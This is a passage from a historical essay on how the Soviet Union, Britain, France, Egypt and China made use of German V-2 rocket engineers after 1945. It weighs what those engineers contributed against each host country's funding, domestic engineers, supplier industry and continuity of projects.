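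By rough estimates, the Air Force sponsored between two-fifths and half of the Paperclip recruits. Its missile chief, Bernard Schriever, told a congressional inquiry that the Air Force had deliberately decided not to keep them as a group, and that most had gone into companies such as Convair and Bell. He thought they were doing as much good there as the team in Huntsville. Schriever had an interest in saying so, since the Army was his rival for missile work. If he was right, keeping a team together mattered less than von Braun's admirers believe, and the "American" missiles had more German help than they appear to.

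In the National WWII Museum interview, Neufeld estimates that the V-2 brought forward the intercontinental missile and the space launcher by as much as a decade in both the Soviet Union and the United States. He also points out that both countries had rocket groups before the Germans came. His estimate covers the V-2 as a whole, including the proof that it worked and the engines that North American took apart, so only some of the gain can be credited to the team at Fort Bliss. That team spent five years with little to do, and it was mainly a lack of money and the weight of the bomb that delayed the Atlas missile.

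The team's contribution is hardest to measure for the Saturn V. For the team's earlier rockets, Thor and Vanguard show roughly what Americans could do without von Braun's group in the same years, but no other American team built a Moon rocket.

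## The Soviet Union, 1945 to 1957: specialists used, isolated and sent home

The Soviet Union gave its German rocket engineers plenty to do at first but very little afterward, the reverse of what happened to von Braun's team. For about a year and a half, they worked beside Soviet engineers in Germany to restore the V-2. After the authorities deported them to the Soviet Union in October 1946, they helped with one more series of tests. Officials then moved the Germans to an island in a lake, where they designed rockets that nobody built. Nearly all had gone home by the end of 1953.

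In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully flew the R-7, its first intercontinental missile, and six weeks later an R-7 carried Sputnik into orbit. The Germans must have contributed most in the early years, unless Soviet designers quietly used the drawings they had produced on the island.

### Joint work in Thuringia

Soviet specialists began arriving in Germany in April 1945, but for a year no ministry in Moscow took charge of rocketry. Aleksei Shakhurin, who ran the aircraft industry, didn't want it. According to Siddiqi's *Challenge to Apollo*, a history of the Soviet space programme, he had apparently asked the country's leading aircraft designers in late 1944 whether missiles would soon have any military use. None of them thought so, and he disbanded the small group in Moscow that was piecing together V-2 fragments. Artillery officers were keener because they saw the V-2 as an extension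 of the Katyusha, but most of them knew little about missile technology. So the first teams in Germany included both artillery officers and young aircraft engineers who could explain the technology to them.

Two of these engineers, Chertok and the engine specialist Aleksei Isaev, settled in the mansion in Bleicherode that von Braun had just left. Chertok and 12 Germans formed the core of Institute Rabe, which set out to restore the V-2's flight control system. RussianSpaceWeb calls this system the most challenging part of the missile. In *The Institute Nordhausen*, a chapter of his memoirs, Chertok recalls a colleague telling Korolev that any Soviet aircraft factory could rivet the body as well as the Germans could, but that the Soviets still didn't know how to make the instruments.

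Rabe also tried to recruit people who had gone west. Chertok told Smithsonian Magazine that his emissaries made risky trips into the American zone, offering good pay, food and the chance to stay in Germany. Few accepted, but Gröttrup did. The Soviets gave him a salary worth $1,250 a month and a spacious house whose owner they had evicted. His first task was to write up the research at Peenemünde. Chertok, who had to monitor Gröttrup's bureau, later told him to start on proposals for longer-range missiles.

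In March 1946 General Lev Gaydukov announced that Rabe and the other scattered groups would merge into a single Institute Nordhausen, with himself as director and Korolev as his deputy and chief designer. Glushko ran the engine works and the test stand. Another factory assembled missiles from what remained at the Mittelwerk. A design office in Sömmerda reconstructed the drawings using the documents from Prague. The people who calculated trajectories worked in a savings bank building.

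Harrison counts about 200 German specialists around Nordhausen at the start, and 1,200 in the whole Soviet zone by the spring of 1946. Including ordinary workers and subcontractors, the institute's German workforce passed 7,000 that summer. A graduate engineer received 60 eggs, five pounds of butter and twelve pounds of meat every fortnight, more food than most Germans had seen in years.

Chertok writes that the German specialists worried about what would become of them if the Russians came to understand everything. Some hoped that the Soviets would at least need them to launch the missiles, but the Soviet army was already forming its own brigade for that.

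By August 1946 the engineers had enough parts for more than twenty missiles but were very short of instruments. Siemens had made the V-2's gyroscopes during the war. The Soviets asked Carl Zeiss, the optical firm in Jena, to copy them, and by September Zeiss had delivered twenty sets. Two of the German specialists, Kurt Magnus and Johannes Hoch, complained that the copies would be less precise than the originals. Chertok admits that this didn't bother the Soviet side much at the time, but flight tests a year later proved Magnus and Hoch right.

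In other areas the Soviets were already teaching each other. Georgy Stepan arrived from the Soviet Union knowing nothing about the electrohydraulic devices that moved the V-2's rudders. Under Nikolai Pilyugin, a Soviet control specialist, he learned enough in a few months to work on them independently at home.

### The decree of May 1946 and the deportation

In April 1946 Dmitry Ustinov, the minister of armaments, asked Stalin for responsibility for Soviet rocketry and got it. He had little competition, according to Harrison. Shakhurin thought rockets were a matter for the artillery, and the head of the ammunition industry was occupied with the atomic bomb.

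On 13 May Stalin signed a decree that made copying the V-2 and the Wasserfall, a German anti-aircraft missile, the first priority. He switched an artillery factory at Podlipki, near Moscow, to missile work, attached a new research institute called NII-88 to it, and ordered a test range. In Germany, Soviet specialists were to work alongside each German and learn his skills. The government set aside 70 million marks and $2 million for supplies and equipment, on top of what it took as reparations. Stalin also told the ministries to have housing ready for several hundred Germans by 15 October.

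So the leadership was planning to move the Germans five months before it moved them, while the joint work was still expanding. Secrecy was one reason. RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow* describes a letter of 7 May in which an artillery officer complained to the secret police that an overwhelming number of Germans were involved and that they had access to plans for the next Soviet rockets. The government also feared that the other Allies would accuse it of rebuilding the German arms industry and demand inspections. Irmgard Gröttrup recalled that Soviet officers had meanwhile assured her family that nobody would send them to Russia.

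Ustinov came to Bleicherode in August and told the Soviet engineers that they had to reproduce the German missile accurately before they made their own. He knew that some of them had found many faults in it and were eager to design something different. "To begin with, prove that you can do as well," he said, adding that anyone who didn't want to could look for other work.

Early on 22 October, some 2,500 security officers, accompanied by soldiers, went to the specialists' homes and told them to pack. The soldiers loaded the furniture too. *Gorodomlya Island*, a memoir by the deportee Albring, gives an editorial count of close to 7,000 people, including families, on 92 trains. Wives could stay behind, and a few apparently did. When Gröttrup asked how soon they could return, Ustinov joked that they could go home once they could fly around the world in a rocket. Gröttrup dictated a protest on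 the train. Officials returned it in December and warned him that he might end up in the Urals unless he cooperated.

The secret police had listed 500 people for Ustinov's ministry. According to Russian data cited by RussianSpaceWeb, 177 rocket specialists actually came, 24 of whom had doctorates. That is close to von Braun's estimate of no more than 200.

### Podlipki, Khimki and Gorodomlya

NII-88 employed 136 of the rocket specialists. Of these, 73 went straight to Gorodomlya, an island in Lake Seliger about 200 miles northwest of Moscow, while Gröttrup and others worked at Podlipki. A further 23 joined Glushko's engine bureau at Khimki, on the edge of Moscow, where some became deputy heads of workshops. Another group worked on guidance at a separate institute. Gröttrup called the allocation a "cattle market". As many as 30 of his former employees had gone to other ministries, and he had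 received Germans from other enterprises in their place.

Podlipki was not ready to build rockets. Equipment from Germany lay in the snow beside the railway, turning into scrap. The design offices lacked tools and even tables, and many drawings had disappeared on the journey or ended up with rival ministries. At the end of April 1947 Gröttrup went on strike and offered to resign as head of the German group. He was frustrated that he could learn so little about NII-88's other work and that some Soviet colleagues wouldn't cooperate. By July he was back at work full time.

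His complaint was not about money. The monthly salaries that RussianSpaceWeb gives for NII-88 in 1947 and 1948 show how well the institute paid its Germans:

| Employee | Nationality | Post or training | Roubles a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gröttrup | German | Head of the German group | 8,500 |
| Korolev | Soviet | Chief designer | 6,000 |
| Magnus | German | Guidance specialist with a doctorate | 6,000 |
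| Yuri Pobedonostsev | Soviet | Chief engineer of the institute | 5,000 |
| Graduate engineers | German | Degree in engineering | 4,000 |
| Vasily Mishin | Soviet | Korolev's deputy | 2,500 |

An average Russian engineer earned about 1,000 rubles. The Gröttrups had a six-room villa and a chauffeur, but Gröttrup had authority only over his German team, while Korolev was building a network of factories and institutes to make his rockets.

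In the second half of 1947 the authorities began moving the Podlipki group to Gorodomlya Island. By January 1949 the island held all but two of the 172 Germans working for Ustinov's ministry. Zak's *History of the Gorodomlya Island* describes a well-equipped design centre with an electronics laboratory, a wind tunnel and a stand for testing engines. The Germans planted gardens, built a tennis court and played in an orchestra. A barbed-wire fence surrounded the island, and families of three shared a single room. In 1950 bread ran so short that people fought for it in the shop.

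The Germans on the island still earned, on average, nearly three times as much as a Russian engineer. But they had very limited contact with the rest of the rocket industry and couldn't find subcontractors on the mainland, so they had no way to turn a design into a missile. Smithsonian Magazine describes disillusionment with the work as a worse problem than the living conditions or even the lack of freedom, and mentions depression, heavy drinking and suicide attempts.

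### The tests of 1947 and 1948

The Germans helped the Soviets fire the V-2 before most of them went to the island. In August 1947, Gröttrup and several colleagues travelled to the new test range at Kapustin Yar, in the empty steppe north of the Caspian Sea. The engineers lived and worked there in trains that German firms had built for the purpose, which had laboratories, workshops and an armoured car for controlling the launch.

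In October and November they launched 11 missiles made of German parts, some assembled in Thuringia and others at Podlipki. Five reached the target. Harrison judges this roughly equal to the Germans' own wartime success rate, though Dornberger claimed that rate was considerably higher. *The Forgotten Rocketeers* (Kokonos and Johnson, War on the Rocks, 2019) reports that at least one missile strayed as much as 180 kilometres from its path. Magnus and Hoch helped fix the guidance fault, and each of the 13 Germans at the range received a bonus of 15,000 roubles.

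This episode shows more clearly than any other in the Soviet programme what German specialists could add to captured hardware and drawings. It resembles the help a few Peenemünde veterans gave North American Aviation with its exploding engines.

A year later, with no Germans present, Soviet engineers fired 12 R-1s, copies of the V-2 made from Soviet parts, with a better tail section and guidance system. Seven reached the target. The launches showed that the Soviet Union could now make large rockets in its own factories and launch them with its own crews, though a difference of two hits is too small to show that the R-1 was the better missile. Kokonos and Johnson note that Soviet engineers didn't perfect the R-1 until 1950, when its short range and poor accuracy had already made it obsolete as a weapon. They argue, much as Ustinov had in Bleicherode, that its real value was the experience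 Soviet engineers gained by copying the German missile.

In May and June 1949 Korolev successfully tested the R-2, which had a range of 600 kilometres. Soviet engineers had clearly gone beyond what Germany could do in 1945. Von Braun's team first flew the Redstone four years later, with only about half the R-2's range, though the Army had designed it to carry an atomic bomb. The quality of the German recruits can't explain the Soviet lead, because the Soviet Union had the less experienced group and had largely stopped using them by 1949. The Soviet government had made long-range missiles a priority in 1946, while the US Army gave its Germans no comparable project until 1950.

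### Rockets on paper

In the summer of 1947 Gröttrup's group also started designing a successor to the V-2, the G-1 (also called the R-10). Like the R-2, it had a warhead that detached in flight. The V-2's warhead stayed attached, and many V-2s broke up on the way down. If only the warhead has to survive the heat of re-entry, the rest of the missile can be much lighter.

Gröttrup saved more weight by making the propellant tanks carry the loads of flight, with only a thin partition between the fuel and the oxygen. Korolev had wanted both tanks to form the outer wall of the R-2, but during 1947 he put the oxygen tank inside a protective casing, as on the V-2.

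Sixty Soviet experts and officials gathered at NII-88 in September 1947 to hear Gröttrup present the G-1, using twelve huge drawings. Mishin, one of the two official reviewers, was generally positive but said that the R-2 would be easier for Soviet industry to make. As Korolev's deputy he was hardly neutral, but his argument was reasonable because the country was still struggling to copy the V-2. The council approved the G-1 and asked for more detail.

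A second review followed in December 1948. Pobedonostsev said the Germans deserved "praise and honor" for making real parts of the rocket with so little equipment. Gröttrup told the council that more work on the G-1 would be pointless unless his group could develop and test it in full. He learned that Korolev already had official approval for the R-2.

In April 1949 Ustinov visited the island and asked the Germans for a rocket that could carry three tons 3,000 kilometres. They didn't know that Korolev was working on the same requirement. After considering as many as ten layouts, they settled on a slim, cone-shaped, single-stage rocket, the G-4, or R-14. Its shape made it stable enough in the air to do without fins. A single engine with 100 tons of thrust, four times the V-2's, would steer the rocket by swivelling up to four degrees. Propellant would make up about nine-tenths of its weight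 at launch, compared with two-thirds for the V-2.

Gröttrup thought it an advantage that few of his colleagues on the island had worked at Peenemünde. "We are unencumbered," he told his wife, according to her published diary, and he thought von Braun would find it harder to explore new ideas. He may have been right about the G-4. But having so few Peenemünde veterans also meant that the Soviet Union had relatively little of the experience that made the V-2 engineers so sought after.

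A Soviet commission took away all the preliminary drawings in July 1949. In October Ustinov came back, apparently with Korolev, who normally avoided the Germans. NII-88 kept asking for more details throughout 1950, but it never invited Gröttrup to discuss the project in Podlipki.

### Why the Soviets shut the Germans out

Ustinov's ministry set up the island branch on 31 August 1946, almost two months before the deportation. According to Zak, its purpose was to employ German rocket engineers while keeping them away from NII-88's main work. So the ministry's plan to isolate at least some of the Germans predated any quarrels they had at Podlipki.

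The obvious motive for isolating the Germans was security. Harrison points out that if they might one day go home, it was better for them to know as little as possible. Even asking them a question could reveal what the Soviets were working on. This secrecy made it nearly impossible to get full value from them, because an engineer who doesn't know what others are building can't warn them about its faults.

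Korolev and Glushko had both opposed deporting the Germans to the Soviet Union. Korolev had lost six years of rocket work to prison, and when he came out he found that Germans were already building what he had only dreamed of. Harrison writes that Korolev had no intention of spending the rest of his career building German designs under German instruction. At Khimki, Glushko's bureau took its Germans off work on a more advanced version of the V-2 engine and gave them lesser jobs, such as designing foundations for industrial buildings.

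Some Western historians mainly blame Korolev's ambition. Zak thinks this is naive, because Ustinov could have put Korolev under Gröttrup with a single order, and Korolev had to work under rivals several times in his career. Zak blames a traditional Russian distrust of foreigners, which Stalin's policies made much worse. In January 1949 the Academy of Sciences called for a struggle against "kowtowing to the West". Such a campaign ruled out putting a German in charge of a secret weapons project, but it can't explain why the group was sent to the island, since nearly all of them were already there. The secrecy rules of 1946 fit the dates better. Because Korolev was hostile to the Germans, the Soviet engineers then did not press for those rules to be relaxed.

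The Germans were also becoming less useful as a group. At Peenemünde, Irmgard Gröttrup wrote, they had been "like one big family". In the Soviet Union the ministries divided them up, the police watched them, and unequal privileges set them against one another. Gröttrup tried to preserve the old team spirit, but according to Harrison, teamwork soon became impossible.

Ustinov saw a use for rival teams. German aircraft designers deported to the Soviet Union built and flew several experimental planes in competition with Soviet designers. But long-range missiles cost far more than aircraft, and Ustinov couldn't afford to take two competing designs past the design stage. He also couldn't combine the teams, because he couldn't put Korolev under a German, and Korolev would have refused German help. Zak thinks that Ustinov kept the Germans partly as tutors and partly as a second opinion, until the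 Soviet Union had other designers who could compete with Korolev.

They had already given one such opinion to Stalin. In March 1947 the Kremlin was considering the Sänger project, a German plan for a rocket-powered bomber that would skip along the top of the atmosphere to reach the other side of the world. The Soviet experts were divided, so Stalin referred the project to the Germans, who tended to be sceptical. The Soviets then dropped it and concentrated on ballistic missiles. How much the German advice influenced that decision is unclear, but it cost almost nothing, and a large rocket-plane programme would have competed with Korolev's missiles for money and engineers.

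### The return to Germany

In April 1950 Ustinov decided to phase out advanced missile work on Gorodomlya. Young Soviet engineers were arriving to work alongside the Germans, and Gröttrup called himself a "walking dictionary". In December a deputy minister asked the group for a short-range rocket that used nitric acid instead of liquid oxygen, which evaporates too quickly for a missile that must be kept ready to launch. Gröttrup refused to lead the project, citing the health risk. Hoch agreed to replace him, but four days later the authorities transferred Hoch and five supporters to Moscow to work on anti-aircraft missiles.

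Glushko's Germans went home by the end of 1950. The ministry chose 20 of the least qualified technicians on the island to leave first, in June 1951. A year later it sent everyone else there home except 20 leading specialists. Gröttrup's family crossed the border in November 1953. Twelve electronics experts stayed behind with five-year contracts and good housing in Moscow.

The Soviet authorities did little to stop the returning engineers from moving on to the West, where American and British intelligence officers apparently questioned every one. In August 1952 military officials from the United States, Britain and Canada met in Ohio to discuss what they had learned. They estimated that by 1958 the Soviet Union might be able to hit any part of the United States with an 8,000-pound warhead if its government gave the work high priority. A representative of Convair called such estimates "highly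 optimistic". An official Air Force historian later wrote that the meeting showed little alarm and no particular urgency.

The R-7 flew the year before that date. Isolating the Germans had wasted much of their talent, but it did protect the programme's secrets. They had spent years cut off from Korolev's work, so when they returned they couldn't tell the Americans how seriously the Soviet government was taking it.

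### Did German designs live on in Soviet rockets?

When news of the R-7 reached NATO headquarters, one senior official reportedly exclaimed that the West had captured the wrong Germans. Chertok rejected the joke's implication that Germans were behind the R-7, writing in his memoirs that the rocket had no German "birth marks". He had worked on both the V-2 and its Soviet successors, so he was in a good position to know, but he also had good reason to defend his colleagues' reputation.

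Willy Ley, a German-born historian of rocketry, went further, writing in 1968 that the Germans had built nothing for the Russians and introduced no innovations. That may be fair for the island, but it can't be right for Thuringia, where thousands of Germans helped put the V-2 back into production.

The main opposing argument comes from Olaf Przybilski, a historian at the Technical University of Dresden. In 1997 he pointed out that the R-7 and the N1, Korolev's unsuccessful Moon rocket, had conical shapes much like those Gröttrup's group had proposed. The Soviets had the chance to copy these shapes because they had taken the G-4 drawings, but according to Zak, no Russian source has yet confirmed that they did. The likeness alone is weak evidence, because both teams had started from the V-2 and worked on the same requirements.

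Other features of the German designs are no better as evidence. Convair had already flown a swivelling engine in 1948. As for the detachable warhead, Korolev presented the concept that became the R-2 in March 1947, about three months before the G-1 project officially began. This doesn't settle who thought of the warhead first, because Gröttrup's bureau, supervised by Chertok, had been under instructions to study longer-range missiles since 1946.

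Kokonos and Johnson argue that the Soviets depended on the Germans for longer, and that German help enabled them to catch up with the United States and briefly overtake it. Their best evidence is the trouble with guidance in 1947 and Chertok's later acknowledgement that German help had saved years of design and development. Chertok could believe this and still deny any German influence on the R-7 if that help saved time only in the early years.

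The rest of Kokonos and Johnson's case is weaker. They treat the Germans' generous pay as a sign of their importance, but NII-88 set those salaries in the spring of 1947, before it moved most of the group to the island, so the pay shows what the institute hoped to get from them. They also write that Soviet planners rated the G-4 above Korolev's competing design, but for the more important claim, that the R-7 contained critical elements of the G-4, they refer only to "some scholars". They are right that some Germans stayed until 1958 to work on radar and guidance, but they don't connect that work to the R-7.

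Siddiqi's view is more moderate and fits the dates better. He considers German technology and expertise an essential catalyst in 1945 and 1946, when they helped the Soviets master the V-2 sooner, but he sees little German influence on later Soviet rockets. Zak gives the Germans on the island somewhat more credit. He thinks their designs influenced Soviet engineers and sped up their work, even though Germans designed neither Sputnik nor its rocket. That is plausible, since Korolev could have learned from how another team solved his problem without copying any of it. But nobody has yet identified a decision about a Soviet rocket that changed because of the Germans' drawings from the island.

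## Britain, France, Egypt and China, 1945 to 1980: the same method in other hands

In the spring of 1946 about 50 German rocket engineers and technicians were still working for the British near Cuxhaven, on the North Sea coast. Britain let them go on 1 May, and France offered them contracts within days. One of those who accepted, Karl-Heinz Bringer, later designed the engine of the Ariane satellite launcher. The Germans who went to Britain had little influence on its rockets. The American and Soviet programmes are hard to compare because they recruited Germans of very different seniority. Britain and France both had access to the Cuxhaven group, but France made better use of it, so the host country's contribution is easier to see.

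### Operation Backfire

Britain's wartime rocket work was small and limited to short-range weapons, mostly for shooting at aircraft. Hall (2019), in *The Other End of a Trajectory*, partly blames arrogance for this neglect, since British planners tended to assume that nobody else could have a weapon that Britain had not developed. By June 1945, after more than a thousand V-2s had hit the country, a committee of scientists was telling the Chiefs of Staff that long-range rockets might make the strategic bomber obsolete.

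The quickest way to learn about the V-2 was to watch Germans fire one. In May 1945 Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied commander in western Europe, proposed a trial of about 30 captured missiles. His memorandum is a clear description of tacit knowledge. He wrote that launching was so intricate that the German technicians had to demonstrate it soon, because their skill "will deteriorate and before long will be lost to us."

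The trial became Operation Backfire, which was almost entirely British by the time it took place. By the end of August it employed more than 600 Germans at a gun-testing ground near Cuxhaven, but only 79 were technicians. Another 120 were military mechanics, and the rest were unskilled prisoners of war. According to *German Engineers* (Becklake, 1993), the British kept the troops who had launched V-2s in combat apart from the Peenemünde specialists to check each group's account against the other's. Most of the missiles lacked vital parts, mainly from the guidance system, so search parties travelled all over Germany to find replacements. The engineers eventually assembled eight complete rockets.

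They fired three. The first, on 2 October 1945, flew perfectly, and the second crashed into the sea almost at once. The third went up on 15 October in front of the press and Allied observers, including three Soviet officers. Three more Soviets had come without an invitation and had to watch from outside the fence. (Becklake dates all three launches between 2 and 5 October, but a reporter from the *Daily Telegraph* attended the one on 15 October.)

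The American army had lent Britain 85 specialists for the trial, and in August it asked for the best 27 back. After weeks of angry messages, the British returned 15 and kept the other 12 until the launches were over. Dieter Huzel, who later built test facilities for North American Aviation, took part in Backfire and thought the British reports on it were more comprehensive than anything in the German files. So by the end of 1945 Britain had complete missiles, a full written account of how to assemble and launch them, and some of the people who had built them.

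Backfire also confirmed that the V-2 could not carry an atomic bomb, the weapon Britain most wanted to deliver. The rocket could carry at most 2,150 pounds, and an atomic bomb weighed at least 9,000.

### How Britain lost its recruits

After the launches, the Ministry of Supply kept the Cuxhaven site open, partly to decide which Germans to bring to Britain. It told the Germans nothing about jobs until March 1946. Hall writes that some officials felt it improper to sign a contract with a beaten enemy. The contracts they eventually offered did not say what the work would be or what would happen to the men's families. The Germans turned them down. The British then closed the site and reminded them that the occupation rules banned such work in Germany.

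Two of the engineers described what happened next in a letter quoted by Becklake (2006), in *German rocket engineers in Britain*. Representatives of the group went to Paris, where officials settled everything in three days and prepared contracts for 50 people. On 10 May the British ministry announced that it had 15 contracts ready. By then at least six of the 15 men had chosen France, and one went to the Soviet Union. Two could not be found and two refused. Two had signed with the French but changed their minds and came to Britain. Only Johannes Schmidt and Walter Riedel came readily. (This Riedel had run the design office at Peenemünde and is not the man who helped North American with its hard starts.)

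Lack of money was only part of Britain's difficulty in recruiting German engineers. Britain was nearly bankrupt and could never have matched the Americans, but France, which was also poor, succeeded by deciding quickly and asking less of the men it hired.

### What the Germans did in Britain

By January 1948 at least 39 German rocket specialists were working in British defence establishments. Six were at Barrow, designing submarine propulsion. The others were at Westcott, which developed rocket engines, the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough, and an explosives laboratory at Waltham Abbey. Becklake judges that at least a third were really draughtsmen or engineering assistants.

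Britain employed German engineers singly or in small groups, and the four sites where they worked hardly exchanged information in the early years. Farnborough kept its Germans at arm's length, and their names rarely appeared on its technical reports until the 1950s. At Westcott they had a free hand with their own projects but could not see all of the current British work. This secrecy was much milder than on Gorodomlya but had a similar drawback. The private companies that began building rocket engines in 1946 and 1947 got whatever German knowledge they had second-hand. Britain also had two leading German specialists in inertial guidance, which steers a missile by measuring its own acceleration. One arrived with ten former colleagues, but the Admiralty showed little enthusiasm and let them go home in 1950.

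Westcott lost its German leader, Schmidt, in November 1947, when a captured German rocket unit exploded on a test stand and killed him and two British technicians. Hall describes him as a submarine engineer who had passed himself off as a rocket expert to get a job. Becklake says he had taken charge of the engine for Germany's Me 163 rocket fighter when its development ran into trouble, and calls him probably the most talented German at Westcott. Becklake's account is more specific. Schmidt's old firm, Walterwerke, worked on both submarines and rockets, which could explain why the two accounts differ.

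The recruits had their lasting influence through hydrogen peroxide, which Walterwerke's engines used to burn their fuel. Peroxide is difficult to handle, and at least five of the Westcott Germans had years of practice with it. They helped persuade Britain to choose it for a family of engines that later powered the Black Knight test rocket and the Black Arrow satellite launcher. Becklake estimates that their experience saved at least 18 months of research and development, though he does not explain the figure. A former head of Farnborough's space department told him that "none of them were anything special," and Becklake broadly agrees, except about Riedel, Schmidt and one or two others.

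Better recruits might not have changed much, because Britain stopped trying to build the long-range missile they would have been most useful for. In early 1947 a missile called Menace, with a range of up to 1,500 miles, was among the armed forces' top priorities. That autumn an official committee recommended relying on bombers for the time being, and in 1948 the Ministry of Supply cut back the research. Becklake considers several reasons why the Germans had little influence, including their quality and the way Britain scattered them, and thinks the most likely is Britain's lack of ambition beyond defensive missiles.

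Britain returned to long-range rockets in 1955 with Blue Streak, this time using American technology. According to *The history of ELDO* (De Maria, 1993), de Havilland modelled the missile on the Atlas under licence, and Rolls-Royce made a similar agreement with Rocketdyne, whose engines descended from the V-2's. De Maria attributes the project's rapid progress to this American know-how. The government cancelled the missile in 1960, after spending about £65 million, because a liquid-fuelled rocket took too long to launch in a nuclear war. So Britain got more of its long-range rocketry from licences than from the Germans it had hired. But a country could get a licence only from a close ally, and only once that ally had something to sell.

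### France: the engineers at Vernon

According to *Inauguration de la rue Karl-Heinz BRINGER* (Deuker, 2010), France hired about 75 people from Peenemünde in 1946 and gathered them in a village in the Black Forest. In 1947 they began moving to a new army laboratory at Vernon, northwest of Paris. Karl-Heinz Bringer had led a group working on V-2 propulsion and had taken part in Operation Backfire. He chose the French contract over the British one because it was less restrictive.

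The laboratory's first task was to build a large rocket like the V-2, but it never flew one. Varnoteaux (2024), in *Comment la France est devenue une puissance spatiale*, explains that the war in Indochina forced the army to choose what to pay for. Rothmund (1997), in *50 Years of Rocket Propulsion in Vernon*, dates the end of the project to 1949. France abandoned its large rocket at about the same time as Britain, but it gave the Vernon engineers a smaller one to build.

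The Véronique was a sounding rocket, which carries instruments up through the atmosphere and lets them fall back. The version that France built for the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58 had under 5 tonnes of thrust, about a fifth of the V-2's, and could lift 60 kilograms to 200 kilometres. It burned turpentine with nitric acid, fed from pressurised tanks, an older method that the V-2 had replaced with a turbopump. A rocket this small didn't need a turbopump, and the simpler engine was cheap and reliable. Bringer counted 79 successes in 79 firings of the engine.

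A Véronique rocket carried France's first space experiment to 104 kilometres in October 1954. The French physicist Étienne Vassy and the German physicist Karl Rawer had designed the experiment to study how radio waves travel through the upper atmosphere. In March 1959 two more Véroniques released clouds of sodium, which revealed the boundary between the lower and upper atmosphere. The newspapers were delighted, and Varnoteaux thinks the success helped convince Charles de Gaulle's government to build long-range missiles for its nuclear force. Work on this small research rocket had kept the team in practice for about ten years, until the state again wanted large rockets.

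By then the Germans were a small part of French rocketry. During the 1950s the armed services, state laboratories and firms such as Matra ran nearly a hundred rocket programmes, with test ranges in the Algerian desert. In 1959 the government brought the main companies together in a single firm, Sereb, to design the missiles. After the Americans hesitated to help, Sereb went ahead alone, testing each technology on a separate rocket before combining them. Its engineers then offered to turn the test rockets into a cheap satellite launcher, Diamant, with a liquid-fuelled first stage from Vernon and a solid-fuelled second stage. On 26 November 1965 Diamant made France the third country to launch its own satellite, more than eighteen years after Bringer had arrived at Vernon. The United States and the Soviet Union had each taken about twelve years or less. Diamant succeeded in 10 of its 12 flights,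 according to the French space agency (CNES, 2014).

Diamant's second version reached the limit of pressurised tanks, and the Vernon works returned to turbopumps. DLR's *Viking engine*, a page from the German space agency, says that work on the new engine started in 1965 with a thrust of 190 kilonewtons. Deuker writes that Bringer started on a pump for Diamant in 1968. Both dates may be right if the general project came before the pump. By 1971 the engine, now called Viking, had reached 540 kilonewtons, a little over twice the V-2's thrust. Bringer retired in 1976. On 24 December 1979 Viking engines powered the first two stages of Ariane on its first successful flight. The works had built more than 1,000 of them by the time Ariane 4 retired in 2003.

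Ariane therefore does descend from work at Peenemünde, and Bringer took part in most of that development. How much France needed him is less certain. Deuker was speaking at the naming of a street after Bringer, and Rothmund worked for the company that made the engine, so neither had much reason to play down the work done at Vernon. Becklake suspects that Britain, France and even America could have learned what the Germans knew and sent them home, as the Soviet Union did, with no difference in the long run. Bringer's career doesn't fit that view well, because he did his most important work more than twenty years after the war. By then his knowledge of the V-2 was long out of date, but he was a very good engine designer whose laboratory had kept him busy.

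The closest France came to a rocket programme without Germans was the work of Jean-Jacques Barré, an army engineer who had secretly designed a liquid-fuelled missile during the occupation. One of his rockets flew 60 kilometres in 1945. An improved version, Eole, failed twice in November 1952, and the army dropped it. Those two failures are weak evidence that France needed the Germans, because von Braun's first Redstone also came down early and the US Army let him continue.

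### Egypt and China

The account of Egypt and China here follows the commonly told outline, which is less trustworthy than the archival work on Britain. Around 1960 Gamal Abdel Nasser's government hired German engineers to build missiles that could reach Israel. The best known, Wolfgang Pilz, had worked for the French at Vernon and is probably the Pilz whom Becklake lists as refusing a British contract in 1946. In July 1962 Egypt test-fired its rockets and then paraded them through Cairo.

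The engineers got rockets to fly within a few years, but never gave them a guidance system accurate enough to hit a chosen target. Egypt had almost no electronics industry and bought many of its parts abroad. Israeli agents sent letter bombs and threatened the engineers and their families, while Israel pressed West Germany to bring them home. Most had left by the middle of the decade, and the programme faded without producing a usable weapon. It is hard to say whether it would have succeeded if they had stayed. The Soviets had the same guidance problem in 1947, but their own specialists worked beside the Germans who helped to solve it.

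China's most famous recruit was a Chinese engineer, Qian Xuesen, who had belonged to the rocket group at the California Institute of Technology and had gone to Germany in 1945 to question von Braun for the American military. In 1950 the US government accused him of communist sympathies and stopped him from leaving the country. It let him go in 1955, and the next year he became head of China's new missile research academy. He knew American rocketry up to about 1950 and had taught at two of the best American universities. But he had never run the production of a large missile, and no one person could have supplied everything a factory needed.

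From the end of 1957, the Soviet Union sent China R-2 missiles, the longer successor to its copy of the V-2, along with drawings and advisers on building and firing them. Moscow called the advisers home in the summer of 1960 as relations between the two governments broke down. They had evidently passed on most of what China needed to copy the R-2, because it launched its own version that November. The first missile that Chinese engineers designed for a longer range crashed in 1962 and did not fly successfully until 1964. China launched a satellite in 1970 and fired an intercontinental missile over its full range in 1980.

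That sequence allows a rough division of the credit. The missiles and drawings gave China a design to copy, and the advisers sped up the copying. Qian's contribution is clearer after 1960, when Chinese engineers had to find out for themselves why a new design failed, and someone had to decide what to build next and train people to build it. But he worked alongside other scientists who had returned from abroad and thousands of new graduates, so the sequence can't show how the programme would have gone without him.

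### Comparing the four hosts

| | Britain | France | Egypt | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Long-range work cut in 1948, resumed in 1955 | Modest until 1959, then a national priority | A government priority for a few years | A government priority from 1956 |
| Domestic engineers | Experienced with small rockets | Several groups of their own, some from before the war | Few with rocket experience | A few trained abroad, and many new graduates |
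| Supplier industry | Strong aircraft and engine firms | Rebuilt after 1945, with many rocket firms by the 1950s | Weak, so it bought parts abroad | Weak at first, built up with Soviet help |
| Continuity | A gap of about seven years in long-range work | One laboratory from 1946 to Ariane | About five years | Unbroken from 1956 to 1980 |

Continuity seems to have mattered most. Britain had the strongest industry of the four and employed Peenemünde engineers before France did, yet its long-range work stopped for seven years. France spent little at first but always gave its team a rocket to build. Most of Britain's German rocket engineers also stayed for the rest of their careers, so keeping the people was not enough. They needed a series of projects, each somewhat harder than the one before. Domestic engineers were the next most important factor, because they determined what remained when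 the foreigners went home. China's work continued after its foreign advisers left in 1960, while Egypt's did not outlast the departure of its German engineers.

Four cases are too few to establish whether continuity led to success. Continuity is partly a result of success, since governments tend to keep funding rockets that work, as France did with Véronique. France and China also wanted missiles to carry their own nuclear weapons, which gave them a reason to persist that Egypt lacked. Britain wanted the same thing, but it could stop developing its own missiles because it already had good bombers and later had an ally willing to sell it missiles.

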